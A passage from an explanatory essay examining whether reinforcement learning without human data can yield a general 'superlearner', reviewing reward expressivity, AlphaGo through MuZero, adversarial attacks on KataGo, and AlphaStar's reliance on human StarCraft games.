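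There is also more mathematical work on which goals a reward can express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by a *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the present situation and action. For example, suppose an agent passes through two rooms and should turn the same way in both, left or right. If always turning left and always turning right both earn the maximum, then both turns must be equally good in each room, so an agent that turns left once and right once also earns the maximum. A reward that also depended on the agent's past turns would solve the problem. Silver and colleagues define the environment broadly enough to allow such a reward, so the proof does not refute their claim.

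*Incomparable* goals are a harder problem for scalar reward. Someone may be unable to rank a friendship against a career and yet not think them equally good, but scoring each with a single number forces a ranking or a tie. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that scalar reward excludes such goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out in full the conditions a goal must meet for a reward to represent it. Both papers examine Sutton's older idea that rewards can express all goals. Their results bear more on what people could ask of a superlearner than on whether one is possible, because an agent might become very intelligent in pursuit of pebbles even if no reward could express everything people care about.

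### Does learning from people limit a model to what people know?

Silver and Sutton write that agents whose training centres on human data "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Whether that is true depends on how the model uses the data.

A model that imitates known answers has the lowest ceiling, but even it can outperform every individual it learned from. Suppose three experts each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. A model that learns to give the majority's answer will be right 78.4% of the time, although it gives no correct answer that was unknown to all three experts.

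A model can also recombine what it has learned. One medical paper might report that a compound lowers the level of a protein, and another that the same protein worsens a disease. If nobody has read both, the idea of treating the disease with the compound is new, even though both findings were published. Recombining human data can produce only what follows from existing knowledge, but that includes much more than the existing knowledge itself. The model still cannot determine which of its combinations are true.

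A checker removes much of that difficulty. Suppose a pretrained model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing a correct proof of some unproved theorem. After 30,000 independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of having written at least one, and a proof checker can pick it out even though nobody knew the proof in advance. Developers can then train the model on its successes. If this raises the chance of finding a certain kind of step from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the chance of finding a proof that needs two such steps rises from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000. Human data affects where the search begins, and it may make some proofs so improbable that the model never tries them, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on what the model can learn to prove.

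According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton argued in June 2026 that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own output. This is a fair description of a model working alone, but not of a model with a proof checker, and LLMs have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The checker's result is a grounded reward in Silver and Sutton's sense. The claim about a ceiling therefore holds for pure imitation and for training that relies on human raters, but not for the combination of pretraining and checkable rewards that LLM developers now use.

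### Sutton, Patel and Karpathy on where to start

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Sutton on the missing premise, that human data is a bad starting point, in a September 2025 interview titled *Richard Sutton*. Patel suggested that imitation gives a model reasonable first guesses, so it gets some answers right and can then learn from experience. Sutton replied that a guess has to be about something, and that pretraining provides no standard for judging whether a guess is right. He argued that a pretrained model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, and that it has no goal because predicting text changes nothing outside the model.

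Patel replied that LLMs had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they evidently could have the goal of solving a problem. Sutton accepted this for mathematics, which he considers closer to computation, but said that an agent has to learn about the physical world from the consequences of its actions. His concession considerably weakens the argument against pretraining. If reinforcement learning can give a pretrained model a goal in mathematics, the lack of a goal is a problem with using pretraining alone and no reason to avoid pretraining altogether.

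Sutton's other argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, his 2019 essay on the history of AI, in which he observed that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He tentatively attributed this to researchers becoming psychologically attached to the knowledge they put in. That would be a reason to worry about a laboratory's habits, but it would not make a pretrained network any less able to learn. In the later Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Khurram Javed, his cofounder at Oak Lab, had no objection to pretraining as long as the model continues to learn afterwards. Sutton, Silver's former supervisor, is thus less strict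 about human data than Silver's company is.

Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how much children learn by imitation. Patel thought they learn a great deal this way, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of seal hunting in the Arctic, a skill with so many steps that no one could work it out alone and each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the account but called such learning a small addition to trial and error. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Learning from others matters more for Ineffable than Sutton's remark implies, because the company wants an agent that can do physics, which squirrels can't.

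Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, responded to the interview in *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025). He notes that LLM researchers treat *The Bitter Lesson* almost as scripture and assume their models follow it, though its author disagrees. He argues that animals are a poor example of learning from nothing. A baby zebra can run soon after birth because evolution has already supplied much of the ability. It could not do so if it had to discover by trial and error how to move each muscle. Developers cannot rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on the internet, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution", a practical way to avoid starting from random behaviour. In a later interview that Willison quotes, he said developers are building "ghosts or spirits", not animals, because they train models to imitate people.

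Patel doubted the comparison when he interviewed Karpathy. According to Zvi's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel argued that evolution packs everything into about 3 gigabytes of DNA, so it must mainly provide a way to learn rather than a store of knowledge. The difference in size supports his argument, since a network with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, over 600 times as much. Karpathy agreed that DNA includes learning algorithms, but said that he aimed to build something useful and that pretraining is what developers know how to do.

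In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues had already discussed a case much like the zebra. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn, so it needs innate knowledge, which they say evolution provides in animals and designers provide in machines. Silver can reasonably answer Karpathy that a simulated agent, unlike a gazelle, can lose to the lion a million times and start again, though this helps only if some attempts reach a reward. Sutton adds that once one machine has learned something, developers can copy it, so only the first has to begin from nothing. Karpathy's argument therefore shows that learning from nothing takes many attempts, but not that it is impossible.

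Asked whether reinforcement learning had shown the kind of transfer a general agent would need, Sutton also admitted, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." He meant that no current method reliably makes a network apply what it learned in one situation to another in a useful way, and that researchers adjust their systems by hand until transfer happens. He counts this against LLMs, but it should also worry Silver, because a superlearner would need transfer at least as much to progress from motor skills to science.

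### What reward, and what world?

Neither the essay nor the company's backers say which reward would lead an agent to language or physics. Sutton told Patel that the reward is arbitrary, but that it should probably include something for a growing understanding of the environment. An agent rewarded whenever something surprises it can watch random static forever, because static never becomes predictable. Rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions avoids this problem, because the agent can't get better at predicting static. But that reward still gives the agent no reason to pay more attention to the motion of planets than to the pattern of cracks in a wall.

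Silver and colleagues suggest that the pursuit of food might be enough to make an agent learn language, if it can eat only by understanding directions, bargaining with others or giving instructions. But the agent needs someone to talk to. If it talks to people, their speech is effectively human data, although the agent meets it as experience. If it talks only to other agents, they may invent a language of their own, which would not be English. Vamplew and colleagues cite work in which reward-maximising agents developed simple languages that build complex messages from parts. Huang and Lin hope the superlearner will "rediscover" language. It might, but it would still need to learn from people before it could explain its discoveries to them.

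Physics presents a different problem, because the laws of a simulated world are whatever its programmers wrote. Huang and Lin imagine a machine that "derives the laws of physics from first principles". If the programmers wrote Newton's laws, a brilliant agent might recover them, but it would only be learning human knowledge through the simulator. It could never discover relativity, because nothing in its world would behave relativistically. To find physics that nobody knows, it must at some point do experiments in the real world, and these are slow. If each of AlphaProof's 100 million proofs had been an experiment that took a day, one laboratory would have needed about 274,000 years to do them all, and a thousand laboratories would have needed 274 years.

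Mathematics largely avoids this problem because a proof checker applies the real rules and works quickly. Even there, rewarding each new proof would not be enough, since an agent could collect the reward forever by proving that 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, and so on. Either a person has to decide which theorems are interesting, or the reward has to include some measure of how interesting they are.

Silver and colleagues treat the choice of environment as secondary, arguing that an agent in any sufficiently complex one will develop some form of intelligence, just as human brains develop in very different cultures. But Ineffable has promised particular achievements, including science and technology, and the less specific the reward is, the more the environment must require the abilities behind them. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles on an endless flat beach covered in them needs only to walk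 and bend down. It would have no need to understand tides unless the beach had them, and it couldn't found a company without an economy.

There are a few ways to get a richer world. Many agents could compete in one environment, so that the problems get harder as the agents improve, as in self-play. That might produce cunning and perhaps language, but the environment's physics would stay the same. Engineers could also build a detailed simulator by hand. When Huang pointed out to Sutton and Javed that some self-driving car companies had trained successfully in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers that took and how often they had to correct the simulator after comparing it with real roads. He thinks agents should learn from simulators they build from their own experience, so that they can fix errors as they find them. This would keep human designers out of the process, but an agent would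 first need a lot of experience in the real world, where it cannot start again a million times. Ineffable has not said which of these approaches it will try.

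## What AlphaGo's successors learned without human games

The best evidence for Silver's approach comes from board games, especially Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can check every possible sequence of moves.

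### AlphaGo began with human games

Silver, Huang and colleagues trained AlphaGo in three stages, described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). The first stage trained a policy network, which takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. It learned from 30 million positions on KGS, an online Go server, and predicted the human player's next move correctly 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. In the second stage, a copy of the network played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the winner's moves more likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

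Finally, the team trained a value network to predict the winner from a position. Training on human games worked poorly because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share a result, so the network memorised the games instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million games by self-play and trained the network on one position from each, which changed the errors to 0.226 on positions it had seen and 0.234 on new ones. AlphaGo therefore already relied on self-play to learn how to judge positions.

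AlphaGo combined these networks with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a search method that examines promising moves much more deeply than others. The program runs thousands of simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows moves through a tree of positions until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The program adds that position, estimates who is winning there, and uses the estimate to update the average value of every move on the path. When the simulations end, it plays the move it has tried most often.

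At each position in the tree, the search picks the move with the highest score:

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability from the policy network, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the number of times it has tried all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The search initially favors moves with a high P, but the values it finds can outweigh P. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 tries and an average value of 0.20, so its score is 0.20 + 0.07 = 0.27. Move B has a probability of 0.1, but its average value after three tries is 0.30, so its score is 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 and the search tries B next. If B's average then falls to 0.05 after ten tries, its score drops to about 0.14 and the search goes back to A.

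AlphaGo estimated who was winning in a new position by averaging the value network's output with the result of a *rollout*, a quick game played to the end by a simpler policy. Silver and colleagues found that the search worked better with the policy trained on human games than with the stronger one improved by self-play. They think this was because people consider a varied set of good moves, while self-play had trained the network to concentrate on the single best one.

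AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. An improved version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played Move 37, which commentators took for a mistake. DeepMind later said AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. Its search chose the move anyway, and AlphaGo won the game. Move 37 is a good example of AI going beyond human knowledge, but an awkward one for Ineffable, because the program that played it had first learned from human games.

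### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. It used no human games and had a single network in place of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. The network's input is the current position, the seven before it, and whose turn it is. It gives two outputs: p, a list of probabilities for the 362 possible moves (361 points on the board, plus passing), and v, an estimate of the result between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win. The network starts with random weights, so the first games are close to random. Training then repeats a cycle:

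1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The network's p and v guide the search, and there are no rollouts.
2. The search produces its own list of move probabilities, π (pi), from the number of times it tried each move. A move that took up 800 of the 1,600 simulations gets 0.5. For the first 30 moves of a game the program picks at random according to π, for variety, and after that it plays the most-tried move.
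3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. Each position then gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π, and v closer to z.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the self-play.

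Step 4 works by reducing a single number, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the network's prediction of the winner. If the player won, an estimate of 0.2 makes the term 0.64, while an estimate of 0.8 makes it 0.04.

The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. It multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability, adds up the results and reverses the sign. If the search gives two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the network gives them 0.5 each, the term is 0.69. It falls to its minimum of 0.61 when the network also gives 0.7 and 0.3.

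The last term is the sum of the squares of all the network's weights, θ (theta), multiplied by a constant c, which is 0.0001. This c is different from the one in the search formula. The term discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

The cycle works because the network plays better when it searches ahead than when it picks a move without searching. Training teaches it to pick immediately the moves it previously needed 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from this improved network and finds even better moves. The only outside information about who is playing well is the result of the game, which the rules determine.

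In its first run, AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, using four of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, against its opponent's 48. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

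AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play, then dropped some of them in favor of previously unknown variations. It learned ladders, chains of captures that can run across the whole board, only late in its training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn. In Go, at least, an agent rediscovered human knowledge and then improved on it, as Huang and Lin hope a superlearner will do in science.

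### What the Elo ratings predict

Researchers compare Go programs by *Elo rating*, which gives each player one number. The difference between two players' ratings, R, predicts how often each will win:

Probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Silver and colleagues rated the 40-day AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master at 4,858, a difference of 327. Dividing by 400 gives 0.8175, and 10 to the power of −0.8175 is 0.152. The formula therefore gives AlphaGo Zero a 1 / 1.152, or 87%, chance of winning each game. It won 89 of 100. Luck alone would typically move the result of such a match by three or four games, so the prediction was very good, especially since the ratings came from games at five seconds per move and each player in the match had two hours. (The manuscript prints the formula with *e* in place of 10. That would predict only 69%, and it would also contradict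 the authors' own remark that a gap of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning.)

According to *truth from zero* (2017), a blog post on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating of 5,185 is over 1,500 points above the best human players. If the Elo formula holds for a gap that large, a human champion would win about one game in 5,600.

### Did removing human games make the program stronger?

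Huang and Lin write that training the system purely through self-play, without human pretraining, raised its rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. In a commentary published with the 2017 paper and quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), Silver's later coauthor Satinder Singh had already taken the result as a sign that systems trained by reinforcement learning can far outperform ones that depend on human experts.

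Huang and Lin's ratings are correct, but human data was only one of several differences between the two programs. The table below compares the main versions. The ratings come from the AlphaGo Zero paper, except the three-day version's, which a member of a Go forum posted in the thread *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*.

| Program | Human games in training? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
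| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | No | about 4,350 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days, without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master is the most useful comparison because it had the same network design, learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games. It was still 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which is 77% of the 1,446-point gain from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero.

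That leaves 327 points, and human games may not explain all of those either. Master also used rollouts and hand-designed board features, which could have helped it or held it back. Training time was probably not the main difference. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the AlphaZero preprint, gives roughly the same training time for both programs in a footnote.

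Network design mattered a great deal. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games and gave each the same search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's older type of network with a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, gained over 600 points. Combining the policy and value networks into one gained about 600 more. Together, these gains are close to Master's lead over AlphaGo Lee, though they might not add up the same way in a full training run.

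Search mattered even more, adding 2,130 points to the rating of the 40-day network, which was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan without it. All the versions searched during play, so that does not explain the difference between them. AlphaGo Zero's innovation was to also train the policy to match the search results, and Master did the same. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) say the new technique is more powerful because it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". But after listing the differences in inputs, network and rollouts, they also credit "the algorithmic change" with making the system much more powerful. Neither the three-day version nor the 40-day version was trained on human games, but the 40-day version's deeper network and longer training added about 835 points, if the forum's figure is right.

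The paper includes one direct test of human data. Silver and colleagues took the same network as in the three-day run and trained it to predict moves from KGS. It became better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves (54.3% against 49.0%), but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero was also better at predicting who had won professional games, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207. (One sentence in the manuscript reverses this result.) However, the network trained on human games only learned to imitate players, most of them amateurs, and was never trained further by self-play.

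A fair test would train two identical programs by AlphaGo Zero's full method, one starting from random weights and the other from weights trained on human games. Silver and colleagues did not report such a test, and the closest comparison is with Master. The results show beyond doubt that an agent can master Go without human data. They give much weaker support to the idea that human data does harm, which Ineffable needs to be true. Master did rate 327 points below AlphaGo Zero, which is at least the direction Silver would expect.

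### AlphaZero: the same method in three games

AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. It no longer rotated or reflected the board to turn one position into eight, which works only in Go, and it allowed for draws. Its designers used nearly the same settings for all three games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full results in December 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a world champion program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. In shogi it won 91.2% of its games against the champion program Elmo, and in Go it won 61% against the three-day AlphaGo Zero.

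The chess result is especially impressive because programmers and strong players had been refining chess programs for decades. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions per second, while AlphaZero examined 60,000 and used its network to choose them well.

Training AlphaZero took nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. These times make the method look more efficient than it is, because AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate games. Silver and colleagues report in the preprint that it trained on 44 million games of chess. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

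AlphaZero is a general method, but its designers trained a separate network from random weights for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. A superlearner would have to apply what it learned in one field to the next, but AlphaZero transferred nothing, even between games as similar as chess and shogi.

### MuZero: planning without the rules

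AlphaZero still received the exact rules of each game, and its search used them to work out the position after every move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed them from the search. Their program, MuZero, learns a model of its environment made up of three functions:

- The *representation* function turns what the agent has recently observed, such as a board or an Atari screen, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
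- The *dynamics* function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The *prediction* function takes a hidden state and gives a policy and a value, much as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

To evaluate moving right and then jumping, for example, MuZero turns the current screen into a hidden state, applies the dynamics function once for "right" and once for "jump", and uses the prediction function to estimate how good the resulting hidden state is. The tree search repeats this for many sequences of actions.

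MuZero is trained to predict, up to five steps ahead, the rewards it receives, the returns that follow and the moves its search prefers. It never predicts what the screen will look like, and its hidden state can leave out anything those predictions don't require. In a later explanation, *MuZero* (2020), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues compare this to planning for rain, when it is more useful to know that an umbrella will keep you dry than to model the pattern of the raindrops.

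MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers. A version designed to learn from less data had a median score about seven times that of the testers after 200 million frames per game, or 39 days of non-stop play at 60 frames per second.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that in Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with the real rules. This held for searches of up to ten seconds, though searches in training had lasted only about a tenth of a second. In Atari, extra search brought only small gains and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

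MuZero is the best evidence so far for Javed's idea that agents should build their own simulators from experience. But it worked without the rules only when planning, and its real games ran on software that applied the rules exactly, reported the true score and could restart at any time. Most situations outside games involve both chance and hidden information, but the 2019 version assumed that an action always has the same result in the same situation, and it did not handle games with hidden information, such as poker.

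### What games supply for free

Exact rules make a game easy to simulate. Assuming 200 moves per game at 0.4 seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games would have taken more than 12 years to play one after another, and DeepMind finished them in three days by playing about 1,500 at a time. This works because a simulated Go board behaves exactly like a real one, which isn't guaranteed for a simulated laboratory.

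Games also have a clear winner, so the reward is simple and hard to dispute. Even so, DeepMind had to choose the scoring rules for Go carefully. Human scoring can be unclear if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territory, and nearly random players often don't settle them. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a program can apply to any final position.

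The third advantage of self-play is an opponent of matching strength, from the first random game to the last superhuman one. Atari games lack such an opponent, but many award points often enough for an agent to learn from the score. Few other activities offer all three advantages. Mathematics has exact rules, and the proof checker that AlphaProof uses gives a clear verdict, but there is no natural opponent. StarCraft II has all three, but AlphaStar's developers still began with human games.

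In 2017 Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques would work on "other structured problems", such as protein folding, energy use and new materials. DeepMind's AlphaFold later made a breakthrough in predicting protein structures, but it learned from structures that scientists had already worked out in the laboratory, not by self-play.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman program

An agent that learns by playing against itself can still have serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for them in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, with some hand-designed additions. They trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could see the network's output for any position, but not its weights.

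The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and trained a new attacker.

The new attacker exploited a deeper flaw by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and letting them all be captured at once. KataGo lost 1,007 of 1,052 games when running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than any human. With 10 million simulations per move, it still lost 72% of the time. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without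 further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

The attackers that beat KataGo are poor Go players. Amateurs can beat them, even though KataGo beats those amateurs. Elo ratings can't describe this cycle, because they give each player a single number and so must rank all three in order. AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating of 5,185 therefore measures its strength against the programs it played, and it could still lose to a much weaker player using the right trick.

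KataGo trained against opponents that played like it and shared its blind spot, so its self-play fell short of the theoretical ideal, which ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wojciech Czarnecki, now an Ineffable cofounder, and his colleagues argued in 2020 that such cycles become less common in games like Go as players improve. Wang and colleagues found a large exception at a superhuman level. They also describe similar work by Timbers and colleagues, who attacked a replica of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when the replica did not search and 65% when it used 800 simulations per move.

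KataGo's latest networks still had the flaw with the ring of stones after the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of training on a single GPU. This casts doubt on the lesson drawn from AlphaGo's delusions, that longer training cures such errors. Silver's team had checked only errors it already knew about. None of this shows that human games would have protected KataGo.

Silver could fairly object that the attackers faced a fixed opponent, whereas a superlearner would keep learning and adapt after a few defeats. The obvious defence is *adversarial training*, in which the program practises against the attack until it stops losing. Wang and colleagues tested versions of KataGo trained this way and found that the underlying weakness remained.

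## Why AlphaStar needed human games of StarCraft

Two years after AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II, but it relied on human games to get there. Silver led the project with Oriol Vinyals, and three of Ineffable's cofounders worked on it. When the team removed the human data as an experiment, the agent could barely play, which is the most awkward result for Ineffable in Silver's record.

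### What makes StarCraft II harder than Go

In a standard match, two players each choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather the resources needed for buildings, armies and research. A player who loses every building loses the game.

StarCraft players see enemy units only when their own units are nearby, so they have to send scouts and guess the rest, whereas Go players see the whole board. At each step, the agent must decide what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to act next. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of choices per step at about 10²⁶, compared with about 250 in Go. A game lasts around ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, but the agent receives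 a reward only at the end, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

AlphaStar also played without tree search, because search needs an accurate model of what will happen next. In Go, search gave AlphaGo Zero's network a better set of moves to copy at every turn. Without search, AlphaStar had to learn from the game's final result which of its thousands of actions had helped.

### The exploration problem

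In the earlier example of the two doors, an agent choosing at random made all 20 choices correctly about once in a million attempts. Now suppose the agent first copies people and makes each choice correctly 90% of the time. It then gets all 20 right about once in eight attempts (0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%), so reinforcement learning has many successes to learn from.

More computing power barely helps the random agent. Doubling its attempts lets it reach a reward only one choice further away, and multiplying them by a thousand extends that distance by only ten choices.

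In StarCraft, an agent can also get stuck with a weaker strategy because a better one loses at first. Vinyals and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might eventually work better, but the agent would have to follow a precise sequence of steps to build them and then practice a lot to use them well. Suppose it wins 50% of its games with ground units, 5% with aircraft it handles badly, and 60% with aircraft it has mastered. It loses nearly all its first games with aircraft, so training makes it less likely to build them and it never reaches the 60%.

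DeepMind wrote in its announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), that a system with no prior knowledge had "almost no chance" of finding good strategies in StarCraft, even with strong self-play and a varied set of opponents.

### Imitation, then a league

DeepMind first trained a network to predict human players' actions, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It then trained the network further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. This version, trained only by imitation, was already better than 84% of ranked human players.

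Reinforcement learning followed, but plain self-play works poorly in StarCraft because strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that learns to beat its latest self may forget how to beat an older one. DeepMind therefore built a *league*, which kept frozen copies of agents from throughout training as opponents. It had three kinds of agent:

- *Main agents*, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and most of the rest against past players.
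- *Main exploiters* played only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- *League exploiters* looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

The main agents met difficult opponents more often. If an agent beat an opponent with probability x, the league gave that opponent a weight of (1 − x)ᵖ, where a larger p concentrates games on the hardest opponents. With p = 2, three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time have weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games.

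The exploiters played much the same role as the attackers that later beat KataGo, except that the main agents could learn from losing to them. In a smaller test, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The full league trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's TPU chips, and produced almost 900 players.

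DeepMind used two other techniques that are relevant to Ineffable's plans. AlphaStar often learned from games played by a slightly outdated policy, so it used V-trace, a correction that Lasse Espeholt, now an Ineffable cofounder, had developed with colleagues. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.4 and the current one would choose it with probability 0.1, the action counts a quarter as much. DeepMind also let the value function see the opponent's side of the game during training, which raised the average win rate from 22% to 82% in a test against fixed opponents. Hidden information like this can be made available in a simulator, but usually not in the real world.

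### How human data steered the later training

The human games did more than provide a starting point. Throughout reinforcement learning, DeepMind penalised agents for moving away from the imitation policy. The penalty was a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. In one common form it is

D = Σ p(a) ln[p(a) / q(a)]

where p(a) is the probability that the imitation policy gives to action a, q(a) is the current policy's probability, and Σ means adding up over all the actions. Suppose the imitation policy opens with aircraft 30% of the time and ground units 70%. If the current policy reduces aircraft to 20%, the penalty is only 0.03, but at 1% it is 0.78. The agent can therefore change its preferences cheaply, but it pays heavily for almost abandoning something that people do.

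DeepMind also summarised the strategy in each human game, including the first 20 units and buildings the player made. In some training games, a main agent received one of these summaries and earned extra reward for following it. This kept the agent practising openings it might otherwise have dropped too soon.

Even the exploiters, the agents trained to find new weaknesses, repeatedly started from human strategies. After DeepMind added a copy of a main exploiter to the league, it reset the exploiter to the policy trained to imitate human games. It did the same to league exploiters a quarter of the time.

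### AlphaStar's results, with and without human data

DeepMind tested AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online service. The agent saw the game through a limited camera view and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and placed above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

About 180 people were rated above AlphaStar. Its best rating was 6,275, playing as Protoss, while Vinyals and colleagues estimated the rating of Dario Wünsch, a professional player on their team, at 6,334. AlphaStar was therefore extremely good, but not superhuman in the way AlphaGo Zero was. The test used only four maps and did not measure whether opponents could learn to exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. An earlier version won all ten games in two matches against professionals, but it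 had no camera limit and looser limits on how fast it could act.

Vinyals and colleagues then measured how much each use of human data contributed. They used a simpler setup with one map, only Protoss against Protoss matches, and much less training. Ratings start at 0, the rating of a program that never acts.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
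| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| Same, plus the penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| Same, plus the summaries of human strategies | 1,540 |

The agent without human data was weaker than the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, which scored 418. Removing human data lowered the agent's score by 1,391 points, nearly five times the gain from adding both kinds of exploiter.

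In the middle rows, reinforcement learning improved the imitation policy by 84 points when DeepMind used human data only as a starting point. Continuing to steer training with human data added another 520. This suggests that human data remained useful after the start of training rather than becoming a burden.

The experiment ran for only 10 billion steps, a little over two days of training at the speed the team reports for its full system, compared with 44 days for the full league. The ratings also mostly measure success against human-like play, because many of the test opponents descended from the imitation policy. Silver said in January 2019 that an early version had beaten the game's built-in opponents with basic strategies learned entirely by self-play. A longer run might have done much better than a rating of 149, but DeepMind did not publish one.

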